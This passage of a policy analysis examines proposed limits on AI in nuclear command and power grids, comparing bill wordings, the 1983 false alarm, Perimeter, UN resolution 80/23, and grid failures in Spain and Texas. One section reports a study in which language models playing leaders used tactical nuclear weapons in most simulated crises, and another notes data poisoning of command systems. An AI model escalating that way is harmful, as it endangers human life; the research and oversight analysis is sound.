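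Since Khlaaf and West wrote in April 2025, three state legislatures have put a casualty figure into law, so companies no longer set the thresholds alone. But the complaint still has force. Under SB 53, a large developer must describe the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities "could pose a catastrophic risk", as the text in AGORA puts it. The developer therefore still decides which capabilities could plausibly cause the number of casualties set by the legislature and, in practice, how high a probability is acceptable. A defender of the law can reply that developers know their models best and that any test written into a statute would soon be out of date. That is a good reason to let companies measure the risk, but a much weaker reason to let them decide how much risk is acceptable.

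Starr's division of labour would be even harder to apply to an exclusion rule for nuclear command. The experts who could estimate the risk work on secret programmes, so legislators would have to accept or reject their estimate without seeing most of the evidence. HSE also notes that one society may tolerate what another will not, and that tolerance may change in wartime. Many of the people a launch system could kill live in other countries and have no vote on the limit.

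## Nuclear command and the wording of existing limits

Nuclear weapons would count as deadly under any threshold, from fifty deaths to fifty million. Nuclear command is also where politicians have come closest to writing an exclusion rule. American senators have drafted several versions, and the leaders of the United States and China agreed in 2024 on a sentence that resembles one. The versions differ by only a few words, but those words determine which parts of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) an AI system could still run.

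### Eight kinds of work

RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, lists the functions of NC3 as situational awareness, planning, decision-making, force management and the execution of commands, among others. A slightly finer division gives eight kinds of work:

- *Warning.* Software has filtered the signals from satellites and radars since the Cold War, because no crew could read the raw data.
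- *Assessment.* Crews judge whether a warning is real. American crews look for confirmation from two kinds of sensor, normally infrared satellites and ground radar.
- *Planning.* Staff choose targets and match weapons to them, mostly in peacetime. Computers have helped with the matching for decades. It is an optimisation problem, so it is unclear whether the software counts as AI.
- *Decision.* In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. No government has acknowledged giving this decision to software.
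- *Transmission of orders.* Networks carry the coded order to the launch crews, who validate it.
- *Force management.* Staff keep track of which missiles, submarines and bombers are ready. Much of this is office work, and the officer's memo chatbot would fit in here.
- *Maintenance.* The US Air Force has used machine learning to predict when aircraft parts will fail, and bombers and missiles have parts that wear out too.
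- *Cyber defence.* Programs watch networks for intruders. Commercial products of this kind often rely on machine learning.

Nuclear-armed states rarely disclose details of NC3, so outsiders can't say with confidence which of these functions already use AI. Officials' public remarks are mostly about data handling. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI could help commanders work through information faster but must never make nuclear decisions for them.

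An AI system's distance from the launch decision is a poor guide to its risk. A bad prediction about a bomber's fuel pump may ground one flight. But a cyber-defence program that mistakes normal traffic for an intruder and cuts a communications link could delay a genuine order. During a crisis, the error could also make a leader believe that an attack on the command system had begun. A rule that mentions only launches would not apply to that program.

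### The false alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow when the satellite system reported an American missile launch, then four more. The computer gave the alert its highest reliability rating. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he said afterwards that he had thought the odds were about even that it was real. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. Investigators later attributed the alert to sunlight reflected off high clouds.

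The episode supports keeping people in the loop, although Petrov could not launch missiles himself, and a launch would still have required officers above him to act on a wrong report. It gives less support to a ban on AI as such, because the satellite software followed rules that people had written, and a ban on machine learning would not have affected it.

Petrov also had other information to check the computer against, as did American crews during two false alarms. In November 1979, a training scenario got into the live warning system and displayed a huge Soviet attack. In June 1980, a faulty chip made warning displays show changing numbers of incoming missiles. Both times, officers checked the sensor data directly and found no attack.

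Some arithmetic shows how much an independent check is worth. Let *p* be the chance of a real attack in a given year and *a* the average number of false alarms a year. If the sensors never miss an attack, the chance that a given alarm is real is roughly

$$\frac{p}{p+a}$$

Suppose a learned classifier examines 10,000 heat sources a year and mislabels one in 100,000 as a missile launch. That gives one false alarm every ten years, so *a* is 0.1. If *p* is 0.001, the chance that an alarm is real is 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. Now suppose the crew acts only when radar confirms the alarm, and radar wrongly confirms one false alarm in a thousand. Then *a* falls to 0.0001, and a confirmed alarm is real about 91% of the time.

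The improvement depends on the two sensors failing independently. If one AI system interprets both feeds and repeats a mistake one time in ten, *a* is 0.01, and only about 9% of confirmed alarms are real. These figures are invented, but others would show a similar effect. A law that kept AI out of the launch decision would permit this arrangement, but one that required two independent readings would not. The second law would also have applied to the hand-written software of 1983.

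Real error rates would be hard to establish. RSIS points out that little training data exists for NC3, and that a system that does well in simulations may perform poorly in actual operations. An adversary might also poison the data, for example to make the system ignore a particular threat. The formula leaves out that danger because it assumes the sensors never miss an attack.

### Perimeter and the transfer of authority

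Perimeter, which the Soviet Union put into service in 1985, closely resembles the launch-authority software among the six test systems. According to Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, the leadership would switch the system on in a crisis. It then checked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and tested whether the links to the General Staff still worked. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, it passed launch authority to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could launch rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners considered a version without the crew but rejected it. In 2011, the commander of Russia's missile forces said Perimeter still existed.

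Yarynich thought that Perimeter made war less likely, because a leader who knew that retaliation was assured would have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. This is a serious argument, since Petrov's alarm was such a warning. But the bunker crew would know little beyond the system's report that bombs had fallen and Moscow was silent, and they would be under enormous pressure to launch.

Most proposed wordings don't clearly cover Perimeter. People wrote its conditions by hand, and RSIS uses "AI" in this setting only for systems trained on large datasets. Perimeter also determines who may decide to launch. It doesn't choose targets, make the launch decision or fire the missiles, so a rule against AI "launching" nuclear weapons might not cover it even if engineers rebuilt it around a neural network.

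### Five American wordings

In 2023, Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck sponsored a bill that would have barred the federal government from paying to use an autonomous weapons system, without "meaningful human control", to launch a nuclear weapon or to select or engage targets for a launch. Because the restriction applies to autonomous weapons, it avoids the disputed legal definition of AI. But the idea of meaningful control is also disputed. The bill defines it as human control over the choice of targets and over the time, place and manner of use.

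In the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress passed a statement of policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, such as the functioning of the weapons, the validation of orders, and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision. The statement bans nothing and sets no penalty, but it is the only one of the five texts in force and the only one that expressly protects the validation of orders.

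Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, S. 4113, would bar the Department of Defense from using AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill would instead prohibit using AI and autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association.

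The two phrases can give different results for the same system. If the president orders a strike and an AI system then picks the moment, sends the order and fires the missiles, a person has made the decision and a machine has executed it, so Slotkin's bill forbids the system, while the committee's draft may allow it. If an AI system instead decides that a strike is necessary, and officers with standing orders to obey it turn the keys, the system is forbidden under the committee's draft but may be allowed under Slotkin's bill.

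Senator Slotkin probably didn't intend that gap. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) describes the bill as prohibiting AI in "the launch or detonation of nuclear weapons", without the word "execution". It justifies the limits on the ground that, whatever the merits of AI, some command decisions are "too risky and too consequential for machines to decide". The stated purpose is to protect human decisions, but the operative clause covers execution, which comes after the decision.

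Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill sets an "absolute prohibition" on using AI to select nuclear targets or execute a launch, according to her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026). Other AI in nuclear command and control would need written approval from an under secretary of defence or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The office's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act Section by Section* (2026) adds that approval would depend, among other things, on realistic operational tests. The bill itself, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), uses the U.S. Code's definition of AI, as Slotkin's bill does, so both leave it unclear whether hand-written launch software counts as AI.

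The table shows how each text treats the functions, with two rows added for the transfer of authority and the physical launch. "Open" means the text sets no limit.

| Function | Markey–Lieu, 2023 | Fiscal 2025 policy | Slotkin, S. 4113 | Senate committee, fiscal 2027 | Gillibrand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning and assessment | Open | Open | Open | Open, unless the ban covers advice | Senior approval |
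| Planning and target selection | Meaningful human control | Open | Open | Open | Target selection banned |
| Decision | **Arguable** | **Arguable** | **Arguable** | Banned | **Arguable**, but AI may not replace human judgment |
| Transfer of launch authority | **Arguable** | **Arguable** | Probably open | **Arguable** | Senior approval |
| Transmission of orders | **Arguable** | Must not weaken validation | **Arguable** | Probably open | Senior approval |
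| Physical launch | Meaningful human control | Positive human action | Banned | **Arguable** | Banned |
| Force management, maintenance, cyber defence | Open | Must not compromise safeguards | Open | Open | Senior approval, if classed as nuclear command |

Another Senate proposal, the HALO Act, would prohibit "removing humans from decisions involving nuclear weapons employment", according to MeriTalk's summary. This wording would require a person to take part in the decision but wouldn't otherwise limit the AI system's role. The system could write the options, rank them and recommend one.

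### Advice, targets and detonation

The committee's ban on using AI "for" a decision could be much broader than it looks. If a president consults an AI-written summary of a missile alert before ordering a strike, the government has arguably used AI for that decision. On this reading, the ban covers the missile-warning classifier and perhaps the chatbot that wrote the summary. On a narrower reading, it covers only a machine that makes the decision itself. The committee probably meant the narrower one, because elsewhere in its draft the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy. The full bill, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), also has a section on establishing an "ecosystem" for AI agents "at scale and speed".

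Gillibrand's ban on selecting targets covers a function the committee left open, but it is hard to apply. Suppose an image-recognition program finds a truck that may carry a mobile missile, a second program calculates which warhead could reach it in time, and a planner approves the pairing. If "select" means making the final choice, the planner selected the target and both programs are legal. If it includes narrowing the options, the ban may cover the analysis of satellite pictures and some of the optimisation software planners already use.

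The word "detonating" matters too. A falling warhead is set off by an automatic fuze, because a person can't do it. A fuze with fixed settings probably isn't AI, for the same reasons as the protective relay. Russia's Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo, is a harder case. A person would order the launch, but the torpedo could then travel a very long way. If learned software determined when it had reached its target, a machine would control the detonation. Slotkin's wording would cover such a weapon if the United States built one, but a ban limited to launches would not.

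It also matters who runs the software. Slotkin's bill binds only the Department of Defense, so it would not apply to an AI adviser that White House staff ran for the president. Some arms control experts told Responsible Statecraft that workarounds in the bills could weaken them or make them ineffective. Under Slotkin's bill, however, the defence secretary could waive the limits on autonomous weapons for up to a year at a time, but not the limit on nuclear launch.

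### Where the fiscal 2027 act stands

The committee's base text, the version that members start from, included limits on AI. Slotkin took this as a hopeful sign of agreement between the parties, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*. The committee approved the whole bill by 18 votes to 9. Slotkin, Gillibrand and Mark Kelly voted against it, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026). The bill authorises more than a trillion dollars of spending, so their votes are weak evidence of what they thought of its nuclear AI clause.

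The House passed its own version on 22 July 2026 on a nearly party-line vote (Lee 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The Senate version stalled over the war in Iran, and that dispute continues. On 3 December, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took the first procedural step towards a combined bill that may include the defence act, government funding and farm legislation. Senators were still negotiating that day, with government funding due to run out on 11 December (Richman 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). As of 5 December, the act has not passed, and negotiators could still reword or drop the nuclear clause.

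### What governments have agreed to

The best-known international wording is narrower than most of the American versions. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This covers one of eight functions. An AI system could detect an attack, assess it, draw up the options and transmit the order without contradicting the statement, as long as a person controlled the decision.

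France and Britain make a broader promise to keep people in control of, and involved in, every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". "Informing" covers warning and assessment, and "executing" covers transmitting orders and launching. The United States made almost the same promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. But this wording doesn't forbid AI anywhere, and each government decides for itself which actions are "critical".

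Both promises appear in the preamble to UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly demands that people keep "control and oversight" of NC3 systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to report voluntarily on how they carry them out.

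The resolution's wording assumes that some NC3 systems will contain AI, although news reports sometimes treat it as a call to keep AI out. A state could put learned software into all eight functions and still comply if people controlled and oversaw it. In another respect, the resolution is broader than a ban on AI, because the word "including" means that the demand for control also applies to systems without AI, such as Perimeter. The Assembly did not define human control, so it left open whether a crew in a bunker provides enough of it.

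The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The nine opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The resolution is not legally binding.

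RSIS summarises the reasons that governments gave:

- Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves.
- The United States, Britain and France objected that the text did not reflect the potential benefits of AI for NC3. China's reasoning was similar, although it abstained.
- Pakistan wanted the text to cover nuclear risks from AI beyond NC3, and thought it overlooked differences in how nuclear states manage their systems and disclose information about them.

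The American, British and French objection is accurate, since the preamble mentions benefits of AI for verifying disarmament but none for NC3. But it is a weak reason for France and Britain to oppose a demand so close to their own promise. RSIS suggests that nuclear states wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct.

The United States objected more broadly to a companion resolution on military AI. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that its delegation feared a step towards a "global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. The United States had voted for a similar resolution a year earlier. The companion text provided for a three-day meeting of states in 2026, while resolution 80/23 put nuclear command on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, which opened in September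 2026.

### The Shenzhen understanding

At the White House on 24 September 2026, Xi urged safeguards on AI and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). They discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

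Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for superintelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Taken literally, this would allow AI to make military decisions as long as humans were involved. Bessent added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

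No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. During the same visit to Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

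| Formula | What it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Human control |
| France and Britain | Actions critical to informing and executing the decision | Human control and involvement |
| Resolution 80/23 | All NC3 systems, with or without AI | Human control and oversight |
| Trump and Xi, 2026, as Bessent described it | Military decisions that AI makes; major military actions | Human involvement; no autonomy in major actions |

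The Shenzhen understanding covers far more military activity than the 2024 statement does. It adds little as a limit on nuclear command, because Bessent's words do not mention nuclear weapons and "involvement" is a weaker requirement than "control".

### Language models in a simulated crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London simulated nuclear crises to study how AI systems might behave in a real one. The language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games against one another.

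In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, announced its intentions and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out strategic nuclear war. Simulated accidents could replace the chosen action with a more escalatory one.

Models used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller ones meant for use on or near a battlefield, in 95% of the games. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare. No model chose to surrender or accommodate its opponent, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Models responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply in games with a deadline.

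That last result is a warning for anyone who plans to test an AI adviser before relying on it. Someone who ran only the open-ended games would have thought GPT-5.2 much safer than it was under time pressure, and a real missile alert would leave very little time.

The headline figure deserves less weight. Even if the games were independent trials, 20 out of 21 would be compatible with a true rate from about 76% to nearly 100%. They weren't fully independent, because the same three models played repeatedly. The models may also have treated the crisis as fiction, in which nuclear threats tend to have consequences. Without human players in the same games, it is hard to tell how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the design. Developers have since released stronger models, which may behave differently. Payne also gave the models the leader's role, which no government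 proposes to give them. The results count against using such models to make or recommend the decision, but they aren't evidence about a program that classifies heat sources.

### How far a limit should reach

Hardly anyone in this debate wants a machine to decide on nuclear war. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, strongly favoured military AI but said in 2019 that nuclear command was the one area where he would pause. In 2024, Michael Depp and Paul Scharre argued that nuclear powers should commit to human control over launch decisions. The disagreement is mostly about the software that informs the person who decides.

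Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on cyber policy, favours weighing the costs and benefits of each use of AI instead of treating nuclear command as a single thing. The eight functions give that approach some support, since the same ban would apply to a fuel-pump forecast and a missile alert. *NATO Review*, the alliance's magazine, has carried an article against a ban. One argument against a ban is that better software could rule out a false alarm sooner and leave a leader more time to think. If a missile's flight took thirty minutes and a classifier cut the assessment from four minutes to one, the leader would gain three minutes.

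The leader would gain the minutes saved by the classifier only if the procedures changed to provide them. RSIS warns that fast machine output may shrink the time for deliberation and diplomacy, and that a model's recommendations can seem more objective than a person's. Commanders may also decide that, because the assessment now takes one minute, they need not wait for as much evidence. A government that installed such a classifier could write the saved minutes into its procedures, but a foreign rival could not see that it had done so.

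Supporters of wider limits think that protecting only the final decision is not enough. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. The experiments on automation bias make that plausible, though none involved nuclear crews. Liao also acknowledged that researchers still lack concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or escalate a war. He wants those scenarios developed before a disaster happens.

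The case for excluding AI from the decision and the launch is strong even without those scenarios, because governments would give up very little by accepting a ban. None claims to need AI for either. Early warning is a harder case, since the alternative to a learned classifier is the kind of software and equipment that failed in 1979, 1980 and 1983. A fair comparison would require current error rates for both, which the governments that might have them keep secret.

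## Power grids and the automation they already depend on

Grid operators publish far more about their failures than nuclear commands do. After mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity on 28 April 2025, a panel of 49 experts spent ten months reconstructing the collapse, in places second by second. Automatic equipment and a shortage of it both contributed to the blackout, which complicates the case for requiring a person to approve whatever software does to a grid.

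### How a grid stays in balance

If a power station fails, the generators still running supply the missing energy by slowing down, and the frequency of the alternating current falls with them. The energy in a spinning machine grows with the square of its speed, so the frequency *f* initially changes at the rate

$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{f\,\Delta P}{2E}$$

Here Δ*P* is the lost power and *E* is the energy stored in all the spinning machines. If a fairly small grid that runs at 50 hertz and stores 100,000 megawatt-seconds loses 1,000 megawatts, its frequency falls by 0.25 hertz per second. With no response, it would reach 49 hertz in four seconds, the level at which continental European grids start cutting off customers automatically.

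Several layers of equipment and planning keep this from happening:

- *Fractions of a second.* Protective relays detect a short circuit and open circuit breakers, typically within about a tenth of a second, before the fault destroys a line or transformer.
- *Seconds.* A governor on each turbine senses the falling frequency and admits more steam or water. Large batteries can react faster still.
- *Seconds to minutes.* In automatic generation control, a central computer compares the frequency and the flows to neighbouring grids with their targets. Every few seconds, it sends new settings to selected power stations.
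- *Minutes.* A dispatch program works out the cheapest way to meet demand, every five minutes in the large American markets. Operators watch the results and can override them.
- *A day ahead.* Planners use forecasts to decide which power stations to start, since some need many hours to warm up.

People can make real decisions about dispatch and the next day's plan, but not at the faster layers of control. If automatic generation control sends a setting every four seconds, one power station receives 21,600 a day. A rule that "a human must approve every action" would either shut the system down or come to require only that a person had approved turning it on.

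Some emergencies leave time for a person to act. Early on 15 February 2021, as power stations failed in a severe freeze, the frequency of the Texas grid stayed dangerously low for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, relays could have started disconnecting the remaining power stations. Operators used the time to order local utilities to cut off customers, which prevented a total collapse.

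### Twenty-four seconds in Spain

The Spanish operators had much less time, and their problem was voltage. Voltage depends on reactive power, which alternating current passes back and forth between equipment without delivering energy to customers. Too much reactive power raises the voltage. Lightly loaded lines produce it, and large coils called shunt reactors absorb it.

According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, operators had used standard measures earlier that day to damp a series of power swings, but these also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. At 12:32:57, generators producing 355 megawatts disconnected in Granada. Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 megawatts across five provinces a second later. Each loss raised the voltage further and made more generators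 disconnect. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first loss, the power lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Automatic schemes cut off customers, but they couldn't stop a collapse caused by high voltage, because reducing demand tends to raise the voltage.

Spain's operators switched their shunt reactors by hand. They had disconnected some while the voltage was low during the swings, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected. Power Magazine explains that reconnecting the rest required decisions and processing, for which the operators did not have time. EPRI, an electricity industry research institute, found that Spain made little use of automatic switching for such equipment.

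Spain therefore already had something close to a human-approval rule for the reactors, and it contributed to the blackout. This is a strong argument for automation but not for AI, because a hand-written rule that connects a reactor when the voltage passes a limit could have acted in time. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the panel's remedies as technology operators can already deploy.

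The blackout also shows how ordinary automation fails. Protection equipment disconnects a generator to save it from damage, regardless of the effect on the rest of the grid. The panel found that many of the equipment's settings broke the applicable requirements or did not suit the needs of the system. People had chosen those settings, so a ban on learned software would not have changed them.

### Where learned software advises and where it acts

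Forecasting is the best-established use of machine learning on the grid. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the company that runs most of the Texas grid, describes learned models that make forecasts more accurate. It also describes decision-support software that gives control-room operators recommendations during fast-moving events. NREL, an American government laboratory, has worked on eGridGPT, a generative model meant to assist these operators. A person can still ignore the output in all these cases.

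A power line that falls on dry ground may draw too little current to trip an ordinary relay, but it can still start a fire or electrocute someone. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, from the IEEE's committee of relay engineers (PSRC), covers neural networks that detect such faults, but classes them as an emerging application. An engineer could connect the same neural network to raise an alarm or to open a breaker.

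Machine-learning models already help control some industrial equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from nine security agencies in the United States, Australia and five other countries, sorts uses of AI by level, from field devices up to office networks. At the lower levels, some modern industrial controllers run small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or help keep equipment in a safe state. The examples come from infrastructure in general, so they don't show how common such models are on power grids.

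Network reconfiguration means opening and closing switches to send power by another route. After a fault, many local networks do this automatically using hand-written logic. Researchers have trained machine-learning agents to do it in simulation, but there seems to be no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 of one switching a live transmission network by itself.

| Timescale | Learned software | Can a person decide in time? | Role |
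|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions of a second | Fault detection | No | Raises an alarm, or acts if it can trip a breaker |
| Seconds | Small models in local controllers | No | Can act alone |
| Minutes | Control-room assistants | Yes | Advises |
| Minutes to hours | Network reconfiguration | Usually | Mostly in simulation |
| A day ahead | Demand and weather forecasts | Yes | Advises |
| Weeks | Prediction of equipment failures | Yes | Advises |

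Advising is harder to separate from acting than the table suggests. Tomorrow's forecast goes to planners, who can compare it with other forecasts, but a forecast for the next few minutes often goes straight into the dispatch program, which sends instructions to power stations. An operator may be watching, but nobody approves the forecast before the program uses it. A rule that let AI recommend actions but never execute them would have to specify whether passing a number to another program counts as a recommendation.

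### Which parts count as the grid

A drafter also has to decide what counts as part of the grid. High-voltage transmission lines and their control rooms clearly do. The definition might also include the power stations that supply electricity and the local distribution networks that deliver it to hospitals and homes. Customers own home batteries, car chargers and data centres, but together these can shift supply or demand as much as a power station does.

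North American engineers already use a boundary that a drafter could borrow. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards, which become mandatory in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. One standard sorts the computer systems that run the high-voltage grid into high, medium and low impact, and the rating determines how strictly a company must protect them against cyberattack. NERC's *CIP-002-8*, the next version, sets these criteria among others:

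- *High impact.* Systems at the control centres of reliability coordinators, which oversee whole regions, and at centres that balance 3,000 megawatts or more of generation.
- *Medium impact, power stations.* Shared systems that could, within 15 minutes, disrupt generating units at one site with a combined capacity of 1,500 megawatts or more.
- *Medium impact, substations.* Systems at any substation that operates at 500 kilovolts or more, and at smaller ones whose lines score more than 3,000 points and connect to at least three other stations. A line of 200 to 299 kilovolts scores 700 points, and one of 300 to 499 kilovolts scores 1,300.
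- *Medium impact, load shedding.* Systems that can automatically cut off 300 megawatts or more of demand without an operator starting the process.

A substation with three 345-kilovolt lines to different stations scores 3,900 and gets a medium rating, while one with four 230-kilovolt lines scores 2,800, which is too low. An engineer can calculate these scores from a network diagram.

The 15-minute test is particularly useful for an exclusion rule. Suppose a legislature barred learned software from every system with a medium or high rating. A learned controller shared by three 600-megawatt units would be illegal. A day-ahead demand forecast would probably stay legal, because a mistake about tomorrow's demand can't disturb the grid within 15 minutes. The company could comply by giving each unit its own learned controller, which would at least limit how many units a single error could affect,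 as with the chargers' update services.

NERC has also had to define "control". FERC's *Order Approving Reliability Standard CIP-002-8* (2026) describes confusion over whether a company controls equipment when it can operate it or only when it has the authority to. The new definition is based on capability, so a company that owns transmission lines has a control centre if it can operate them at two or more locations through its remote-control system. An exclusion rule could do the same, so that an AI system able to open a breaker would count as controlling it even if company policy prohibited the system from doing so. The new standard takes effect in 2028, according to the timetable in Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026).

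But the ratings measure the effect on the high-voltage grid, not danger to life. They generally leave out local distribution, including the cable that supplies a hospital. The 15-minute test also exempts slow mistakes, such as a demand forecast that is far too low before a freeze, so that power stations are not started in time. The 1,500-megawatt criterion applies to one site at a time. The three losses that began the Spanish collapse were each smaller than that, and the largest was spread over five provinces, but together they totaled 2,010 megawatts in 20 seconds.

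Small, scattered equipment is the main gap. Like the million car chargers, household solar panels matter when they behave alike, and ENTSO-E found that many small rooftop generators in Spain also disconnected as the voltage rose. Texas RE's *CIP Roadmap* (Georgoulis, 2026), a summary of NERC's review of its security standards, reports that low-impact systems make up a growing share of what the grid depends on. Its ranking of risks, drawn from an industry survey, puts the manipulation of large loads 13th, attacks on companies that coordinate small devices 17th, and attacks on AI tools 18th. The survey records opinions about attackers, so it gives little idea of how likely an accident is.

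Data centres can disturb a grid even when no AI controls it. During training, thousands of chips may start and stop work together, making the site's demand rise and fall. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026) reports that NERC has seen large customers' demand drop or swing within seconds, leaving operators almost no time to react. In its *Level 3 Alert* (2026), NERC told companies to take a set of "Essential Actions" on the modelling, monitoring and protection of such loads. NERC's proposed definition of a "Computational Load Site", reproduced by PJM (2026), the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, covers buildings used for AI training as well as those used for cryptocurrency mining.

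If controlling the grid includes shifting that much demand, the specimen rule would forbid a learned program from scheduling a data centre's work. A limit on how fast any large customer may change its demand would address the same danger more directly, and would also cover a cryptocurrency mine run by a simple script.

### The death toll depends on the weather

The Texas outages of 2021 would pass most death thresholds. The state's final count was 246 deaths, and Insurance Journal (2022) gives the causes:

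| Cause | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Hypothermia | 161 |
| Worsening of an existing illness, for instance after an interruption to dialysis or oxygen | 25 |
| Dangerous roads | 22 |
| Carbon monoxide | 19 |
| Fire | 10 |
| Falls and other injuries | 9 |

The count covers deaths from the winter storm, and some of those people would have died even with the power on. For example, the outages probably did not cause the death of a driver who skidded on ice. But if they caused all 25 deaths from worsening illness and only one in six of the hypothermia deaths, the total would be about 52, which is above a threshold of 50.

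The method of counting also matters. Texas DSHS (2021), the state health department, included a death only when a medical certifier had verified its connection to the storm. The Texas Tribune (2022) reports that 148 deaths counted as direct, 92 as indirect and six as possible. It also cites a BuzzFeed estimate that the true toll was four or five times the official figure, then 151, or roughly 600 to 750 deaths. A threshold of 500 deaths would therefore cover the Texas grid only if the rule accepted estimates like BuzzFeed's.

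The Iberian blackout affected far more people, but it lasted hours rather than days and happened in mild spring weather. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports interruptions of up to 16 hours. The expert panel had a technical brief, and ENTSO-E's summary of its findings gives no death toll. Press reports at the time linked a handful of deaths to the blackout, some from home generator fumes. Judged by that event alone, a 50-death rule would exempt the grid of two countries.

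A regulator can avoid this by looking at the worst credible outage instead of the last one. Almost any large grid in a cold or very hot climate would then count as deadly. Such a grid might also fail a test of probability. If Texas had an outage this deadly once in fifty years, which is only a guess, that would be a hundred times the frequency limit that Britain's Health and Safety Executive derived from Canvey Island for accidents at industrial sites. Software had little to do with the Texas outages, which happened mainly because power stations and gas equipment froze.

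### Three rules that let AI in

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as "high-risk" if they are meant as safety components in the supply of electricity. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee and stop them. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, has delayed these duties to 2 December 2027.

The category may leave out the software that campaigners worry about most. The Act's preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". A learned alarm on a transformer fits that description, but a learned dispatch program may not, since its job is to run the grid. A regulator could reply that the Act's formal definition also covers components whose failure endangers health or property, and the failure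 of a dispatch program might well do so.

Montana took a much lighter approach. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires a company whose critical infrastructure is controlled "in whole or in part" by a critical AI system to write a reasonable risk management policy, but the company may do so after putting the system into use. The act sets no deadline for the policy and no penalty for failing to write one, and a plan prepared under federal requirements satisfies the requirement.

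The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) originally went further, and its title included "shutdown capabilities". According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, the deleted text required companies to be able to disable the AI's control and return the infrastructure to human control within a reasonable time. Legislators removed this requirement even though it was modest compared with an exclusion rule.

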